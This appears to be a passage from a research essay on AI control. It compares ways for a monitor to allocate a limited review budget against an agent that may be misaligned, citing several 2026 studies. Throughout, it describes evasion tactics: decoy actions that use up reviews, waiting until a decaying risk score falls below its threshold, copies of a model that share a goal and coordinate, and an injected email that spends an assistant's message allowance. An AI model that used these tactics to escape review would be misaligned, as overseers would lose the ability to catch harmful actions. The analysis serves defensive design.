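A more basic difficulty is that an AI monitor has limited capacity to find out who broke the rule, while the authority in the example of Al and Bob can see who did and is limited only in how many it can punish. If the monitor has one review and the announced order assigns it to Al's next trigger, a harmless trigger from Al uses up the review and leaves Bob free to act. An announced order can therefore work only if the first check rarely raises false alarms.

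Copies of one model pose a further problem because they may share a goal. If Al and Bob shared their money, they would lose $15 in total if both violated and $20 if both complied, so they would both violate no matter which of them the authority promised to punish first. With more copies, one could accept the punishment while all the others broke the rules.

In another respect, copies are easier to deter than separate people. If the operator withdraws the whole model after catching one copy, that single penalty applies to every copy, so the operator can't run short of punishments. A mass violation is also easy to detect. Suppose 100 copies each attempt one harmful action, and each action independently has a 5% chance of review. The monitor catches at least one copy 99.4% of the time, though possibly after others have caused damage. But if only one copy acts, the monitor misses it 95% of the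 time.

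## Which budget policies hold up against an agent that tries to drain them?

A rule for allocating reviews has to work both on an ordinary turn and on one the agent has filled with decoys. We compare rules using the running example, in which a turn has 100 actions, five reviews and ten triggers, one of them set off by a harmful action. The agent knows the rule but not the result of any random draw. Its decoys replace actions that would have set off no trigger, so the turn still has 100 actions. Reviewers always recognise harm and approve every decoy, and the agent continues when the reviews run out.

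### Five rules on the same turn

The table gives the chance that the monitor reviews the harmful action. In the worst case, the harmful action sets off a trigger and the agent adds as many decoys as fit in the turn.

| Rule | No decoys | 40 decoys | Worst case | If the harmful action sets off no trigger | Cost to honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Only reviewed actions wait |
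| Highest score first | 1 if it ranks in the top five, otherwise 0 | 0 if five decoys score higher | 0 | 0 | All triggers wait until the turn ends |
| Random draw among triggers | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | All triggers wait until the turn ends |
| Positions drawn in advance | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Only reviewed actions wait |
| Four triggered reviews and a random reserve of one | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 | All triggers wait until the turn ends |

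First come, first served fails even without decoys, because the agent can wait until five ordinary triggers have used up the reviews. Ranking by score is harder to beat, because the agent needs five harmless actions that look worse than the harmful one, and few look worse than deleting a customer database. But if it finds five, the harmful action is certain to escape review.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for managing long-lived personal agents, includes a scheduler that picks the set of checks most likely to catch a false claim within a budget. The scheduler then randomises which claims it checks, on the grounds that a predictable audit is no better than none against an agent that games it. Its formula assumes that the checks fail independently, although checks by similar models often make the same mistakes.

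The three random rules have the same worst case, because they all spread five reviews evenly if every action sets off a trigger. When fewer actions do, drawing from the full list of triggers works much better, but the monitor then has to hold every triggering action until the turn ends. An outgoing email can wait, but an agent can't continue without the result of a database search, so some actions would have to run before their review.

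In the table, "positions drawn in advance" means drawing positions from all 100 actions and reviewing the actions at those positions. The version described earlier counted only triggers, which left most of the reviews unused on a quiet turn. Drawing from all the actions gives a triggered action the same 0.05 chance of review and also covers actions that set off no trigger. It needs a firm limit of 100 actions, since any later action would have no chance of review.

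### Is a random reserve worth one review in five?

The reserve in the last row is one review of an action drawn from the 96 that the other four reviews leave unreviewed. Without decoys, the reserve lowers the chance of catching a harmful action that sets off the first check from 0.50 to 0.41, and raises the chance of catching one that doesn't from 0 to about 0.01. It catches more harm only if harmful actions are more than about nine times as likely to escape the first check as to set it off. With 40 decoys, the loss and the gain are both about 0.01, so the reserve catches more harm if the first check misses more than about half of the harmful actions.

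The better reason for a reserve is that the defender learns from it over many turns. If an agent hid one harmful action in every turn, a single random review per turn would have an even chance of finding one within about 66 turns. If 1,000 random reviews find nothing, the defender can be about 95% confident that fewer than three in 1,000 actions in the sampled pool are harmful, provided the reviewers recognise harm. Reviewing only triggers can't provide that estimate.

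A defender can also use the scores without ranking strictly by them, by making each trigger's chance of review proportional to its score. Suppose the harmful action scores 9 and the nine ordinary triggers score 3 each. With no decoys, the monitor is certain to review the harmful action. With 40 decoys that also score 9, its chance is 0.11, slightly better than under an equal draw. If the first check misjudges the harmful action and gives it a 3, the chance falls to 0.04, but it doesn't reach zero as it would under a strict ranking. (The scores are invented, and nobody appears to have tested this rule on agents.)

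### Separate quotas for each type of action

Separate quotas stop decoys of one type from using up the reviews meant for another, as the caps did in the hospital study. Suppose the ten triggers are two database commands, three outgoing messages and five code edits, and the defender sets aside two reviews for database commands, two for messages and one for edits. If the agent adds 40 decoy edits, the monitor still reviews both database commands. If the monitor instead picked five of the 50 triggers at random, each database command would have only a 10% chance of being reviewed.

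But quotas do worse than a shared pool if the decoys are of the same type as the harmful action. With 40 decoy database commands, two reviews must cover 42 triggers, so each trigger has about a 5% chance of being reviewed, while reviews in the other quotas go unused. The defender could release the unused reviews at the end of the turn, which would bring the chance closer to that of the shared pool.

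A cap on the actions themselves is stronger. If the operator allows only six database commands in a turn, the quota of two reviews gives each command at least a one in three chance of review. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studied which rules a gate can guarantee when it must allow or block each action before it runs. The gate can enforce caps and quotas because it can count actions and block the first one over the limit. It can't guarantee that every payment will eventually be followed by a confirmation, because it can't take the payment back if the confirmation never comes. A cap of six will also stop an honest job that needs a seventh database command.

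### Compulsory review of irreversible actions

A defender might require a review for every action of certain kinds, such as payments, deletions and outgoing messages. This guarantees that each of these actions is reviewed, as long as the defender runs as many reviews as the agent's actions require. The turn in the earlier example, with 4 database commands and 10 messages, would need 14 reviews, nearly three times the budget.

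Compulsory review therefore needs a budget that grows with the number of irreversible actions. This may be affordable when the reviewer is a model. At the prices Apollo Research measured for judging whole coding sessions, 40 extra reviews would cost between about $2 and $36. At 20 seconds each, they would also add about 13 minutes.

The evidence for human reviewers is much less encouraging. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

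*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) modelled an attacker that floods an approver with requests. The attack always succeeded when requests were unlimited, and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time when the system allowed only one pending request and locked the agent out after denials. In a separate simulation of sessions with ten tasks, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything and in 62% when it asked about nothing, even though the model assumed that each prompt tired the approver and made the next approval more likely. The ranking of policies between these extremes changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the study doesn't identify the best number of prompts.

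*ScopeJudge* (2026) argues for putting model judges in front of agents that test computer security because replacing people with models removes the fatigue. Hyrax, a software blog, reports that in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier matched or outperformed human approval in attack tests and in real sessions. Anthropic sells the product, and the comparison is with distracted users rather than trained reviewers, but the gap is large enough that a defender shouldn't rely on users to approve individual commands.

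People may review more carefully when they make fewer, larger decisions. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes. Some of those rejections are probably about taste, not safety, but they suggest that people do read plans. A plan needs only one review, however many actions follow, but approving it helps only if the system then makes the agent follow it.

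### Should the agent stop when the reviews run out?

If the monitor reviews triggers as they arrive and fails closed, it stops the turn at the sixth trigger. No triggered harmful action gets through, however many decoys the agent adds. But the nine harmless triggers in the example would also stop the turn, so an honest agent with the same work would never finish. An attacker can therefore still exhaust the budget to block useful work, which is a denial-of-service attack.

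The share of honest turns that failing closed stops early depends on the number of false alarms. If false alarms occur independently and average four per turn, about 21% of honest turns will have at least six and stop early. With an average of two, fewer than 2% will. Failing closed is therefore practical when the first check raises few false alarms, but a defender whose check raises many would soon feel pressure to turn the policy off.

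The adversary's aims also matter. A misaligned agent that wants to do harm later gains little by stalling its own job. But an outsider who wants to disrupt a company might be satisfied with stalling the agent, and would only need to plant enough material to set off six harmless triggers.

A common compromise is to hand over to a person, as Claude Code does after repeated denials. But a person who has already answered 50 requests may approve the next one without checking it, so a system designed to fail closed may in practice fail open. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety Does Not Compose* that their own defence, which stops the agent and alerts an operator, causes an outage if there are no staff to answer the alerts.

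The system can also block some actions and allow others. Wu and colleagues lower an agent's permissions through five levels as its risk score rises, until it can only read. Similarly, a monitor with no reviews left could let the agent search files and draft messages but hold anything irreversible until someone adds reviews. If the system classifies actions correctly, an honest agent could then finish most of its job, and an adversary would gain much less by using up the budget.

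A defender who judges a policy only by the harm it blocks will favour blocking every action. Ray's method can certify that a gate misses no more than a chosen share of violations, but when the data are poor, the only gate that qualifies may block every action. Ray also shows that records of agents running without a gate may not predict how the gate will perform, because blocking an action changes what the agent tries next. An operator should therefore measure stalled turns with the gate switched on.

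### What should a monitor remember from earlier turns?

A budget that renews every turn gives the adversary a fresh attempt every turn. Wu and colleagues point out that, if failures are independent, a defence that stops 95% of attacks in one task is more likely than not to fail at least once in 14 tasks. A monitor can reduce this risk by remembering suspicious behaviour.

A monitor can keep track of earlier risk with a score that carries over from turn to turn. Let r be the risk detected in the current turn and S the score from the previous turn. The new score is the larger of r and γS, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the score decays. The monitor blocks certain sensitive actions while the score is at or above a threshold.

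Wu and colleagues tested three versions of this rule on agents that worked through ten tasks in a row, with each task counted as one turn. The threshold was 0.5 and γ was 0.7. An early event raised the score to 0.8, and the adversary then behaved well for one, two or four turns before attempting the sensitive action. The table shows the share of 200 attacks that succeeded in each case.

| Risk score | One quiet turn | Two quiet turns | Four quiet turns |
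|---|---|---|---|
| Resets every turn | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Decays | 0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Does not decay | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The decaying score was 0.56 after one quiet turn and 0.39 after two, so the adversary had to wait only two turns for it to fall below the threshold. Slower decay only makes the adversary wait longer. With γ at 0.95, the wait would be ten turns, which is short for an agent that runs for weeks. Wu and colleagues prove that the wait depends only on the initial risk, the threshold and γ, however long the agent runs.

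A score that never decays could be very unfair to honest agents. If each honest agent had a 1% chance per turn of triggering it by mistake, 63% would be under restriction after 100 turns. At 0.1% per turn, just under 10% would be. Wu and colleagues limit this problem by making the score permanent only after the agent or its inputs break a rule that software can check, such as resubmitting rejected work, forging the source of a request or tampering with stored memory. Neither risky but authorised work nor a reviewer's uncertainty raises the score.

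With the full defence, agents completed 96.9% of the honest target tasks, compared with 97.3% when the system had no memory between tasks. But the honest runs were built without the violations used in the attacks, so they don't show how often a real agent would commit one by accident. Wu and colleagues also tested an adversary whose only aim was to make the score permanent. It succeeded completely, and no affected run finished all its work.

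The tested system had no way to clear the score. Wu and colleagues recommend adding a way to do so that requires proof of who authorised the clearance and covers only specified actions. Investigating each case would also use up reviews, and an adversary could try to exhaust them by getting many honest agents restricted.

A monitoring budget policy should therefore base lasting penalties on more specific evidence than the number of alarms an agent triggers. A busy honest agent sets off many false alarms, and permanent penalties for them would eventually stop it from working. It would be more reasonable to keep a permanent record of actions that a reviewer identified as deliberate decoys, and to let ordinary false alarms count for less over time. An adversary whose decoys always pass as ordinary work would still avoid the permanent record.

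### When the harm is spread over many sessions

Memory helps only if the monitor detected something worth recording, and some harms show up only when somebody compares many sessions. For example, an agent might write a program that encrypts files in one session and draft a note demanding payment in another.

Stein and colleagues built a tool called Meerkat to search for such combinations. It groups similar records, then has an agent look through the groups and investigate the suspicious ones. In tests on misuse of AI for hacking and biology, each collection contained roughly 120 or 600 records, including six related ones that the monitor had to find. A monitor that read one record at a time was almost useless in the largest biology collections. With one model, Meerkat did clearly better there but was still a weak detector. Its average precision was 0.14, where 1 means that all the harmful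 records rank above all the harmless ones.

Every method did worse in the larger collections, so harmless sessions can hide harmful ones much as decoys hide a harmful trigger. Spending more on the search helped. On one difficult hacking case, using about 13 times as much reasoning raised Meerkat's success rate from one run in ten to five in ten. A defender could reserve part of the budget for such searches, although they usually find harm after it has happened.

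More reviews don't help if an attack and honest work look identical in everything the monitor can see. Wu and colleagues prove that the monitor must then flag both at the same rate, so catching 90% of these attacks would mean flagging 90% of the honest runs. The defender needs evidence the monitor doesn't already see, such as a signed log of who authorised each request.

### The budget race

A budget can fail even when the system enforces it perfectly. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that may send one message per run. Its user wants it to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker emails to ask for a meeting and adds an instruction to include a private reset code. The assistant follows that instruction first and uses its one message to send the code, so the monitor blocks the legitimate reply.

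Dongol calls this case "Budget Race". The budget limits how many messages the assistant sends but not which ones, so whichever call comes first uses the allowance. In a second case, "Budget First", the assistant sends the calendar before it reads the email. This uses up the allowance before any hostile instruction arrives, so the monitor blocks any further messages. Dongol proved both results with a proof checker, for an agent that follows a plan fixed before it reads anything untrusted.

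A shared pool of reviews has the same weakness, because it fixes the number of reviews but the agent can influence which actions receive them. An operator should use up permissions before untrusted content arrives but save reviews until afterwards, because an outsider can't hijack an agent through a page it hasn't read. However, a misaligned agent may do harm from its first action, so the operator can't leave the early part of the turn unchecked.

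Dongol's other cases show how to make an allowance harder to steal. A hostile instruction can use Alice's approval of the email tool to send something else, but if she approves the exact message, the monitor allows only that message. An attacker who can time the agent's steps may still learn whether a secret matches the approved text, but can't make the agent send a different message. Removing the dangerous tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted content gives a broader guarantee and needs no reviews, but the agent then can't reply to an email after reading it. Like Ray, Dongol notes that a monitor that blocks everything would also count as secure, so an operator has to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

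### Budgeting the agent instead of the monitor

An agent may continue unwatched when the monitor's budget runs out, but it stops when its own budget runs out. Limits on agents are often missing, however. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, for instance by repeatedly retrying a failed step.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against outsiders who deliberately cause such waste. A trusted controller divides the job into fixed steps and gives each a single token allowance. Retrying a step, restarting it or renaming the agent doesn't renew the allowance. If a step uses up its allowance, the controller can draw on a shared recovery pool, which also never refills. The next step begins only after the controller has checked that the previous one was finished.

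The savings varied with the attack. When a tool returned a huge block of useless text, the defence cut token use by 77% at the highest intensity. When false error messages led the agent to keep retrying, the defence saved only 5%. When useless text accumulated over several steps, the defence saved 23%, but the agent completed 43% of its tasks, compared with 57% without it. On ordinary tasks, success rates were about the same with and without the defence.

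Agents under attack completed between 21% and 31% of their tasks without the recovery pool, and between 55% and 64% with it. A monitor that fails closed could likewise keep a small, fixed pool of extra reviews for turns that stall. The pool must not refill when a turn restarts, or the agent could get more reviews by stalling again.

Bounded Autonomy doesn't monitor for harmful actions, and its resource limits wouldn't stop a single deletion, which uses very few tokens. But the limits also reduce the number of decoys the agent can produce. If the agent in the running example could produce only 20 decoys, a random draw would catch the harmful action 17% of the time instead of 10%. Setting a limit that tight would require a good estimate of the resources the honest job needs.

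### Many copies acting together

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents produce more activity than people can supervise. The activity compounds as the number of agents grows, and the problem can exist long before anything visibly fails.

Suppose ten copies of an agent each have a turn like the running example, with 50 reviews between them, and only one copy plans to do harm. If all the copies share the reviews, the harmful action has a 50% chance of review. If the other nine copies each add 40 decoys, that chance falls to 11%, even though the harmful copy has added no decoys and has nothing unusual on its record. If each copy has its own five reviews, decoys in the other nine turns don't change the 50% chance. To lower it, the harmful copy would have to add decoys itself, which could help the reviewer connect them with the harm.

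Separate budgets waste reviews when some copies are quiet and others busy. A compromise would guarantee each copy three reviews and share the remaining 20. The harmful action would then have a 33% chance of review if nine copies added decoys, and still 50% on an ordinary day.

This works only if the agent can't create more copies. If each copy gets its own budget, starting more copies either increases the total the defender must supply or, if the total is fixed, leaves less for each copy. Copies should therefore share the budget of the job that started them, just as Chen and colleagues give no new budget to an agent that changes its name. Risk scores should also be tied to the job and the account, so that an adversary can't escape a bad record by starting a new copy.

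Copies of one model may also coordinate without exchanging messages, since they are likely to reason similarly from the same published rule. Das and colleagues assume that everyone settles on the worst equilibrium for the auditor, which seems pessimistic for separate benefit claimants but is sensible for copies with a common goal.

### Should the defender publish the rule?

Keeping a predictable rule secret helps only until the agent learns the rule. On turns without decoys, first come, first served would catch about half the harmful actions of an agent that didn't know the rule. A random draw catches about as many even when the agent knows the draw is random. Kim and colleagues call for random or varied audits for the same reason.

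The defender must keep the result of the draw secret, which is easiest if the monitor draws at the end of the turn. Denials can also leak information. In one of Dongol's cases, an attacker learns a private setting by seeing which requests the monitor refuses. An adversary could also learn what triggers the first check from the reasons that Claude Code and Codex give for each denial.

It seems reasonable to publish the kind of rule, the size of the budget and what happens when the budget runs out, while keeping the random numbers and exact triggers private. Wu and colleagues similarly tested their defence against an adversary who knew the whole design except for a secret key. Publishing the rule also lets outsiders look for mistakes. METR's test in October 2026 found gaps in a leading laboratory's monitoring of its own agents. A laboratory that prefers not to publish its rule could still show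 it to such testers.
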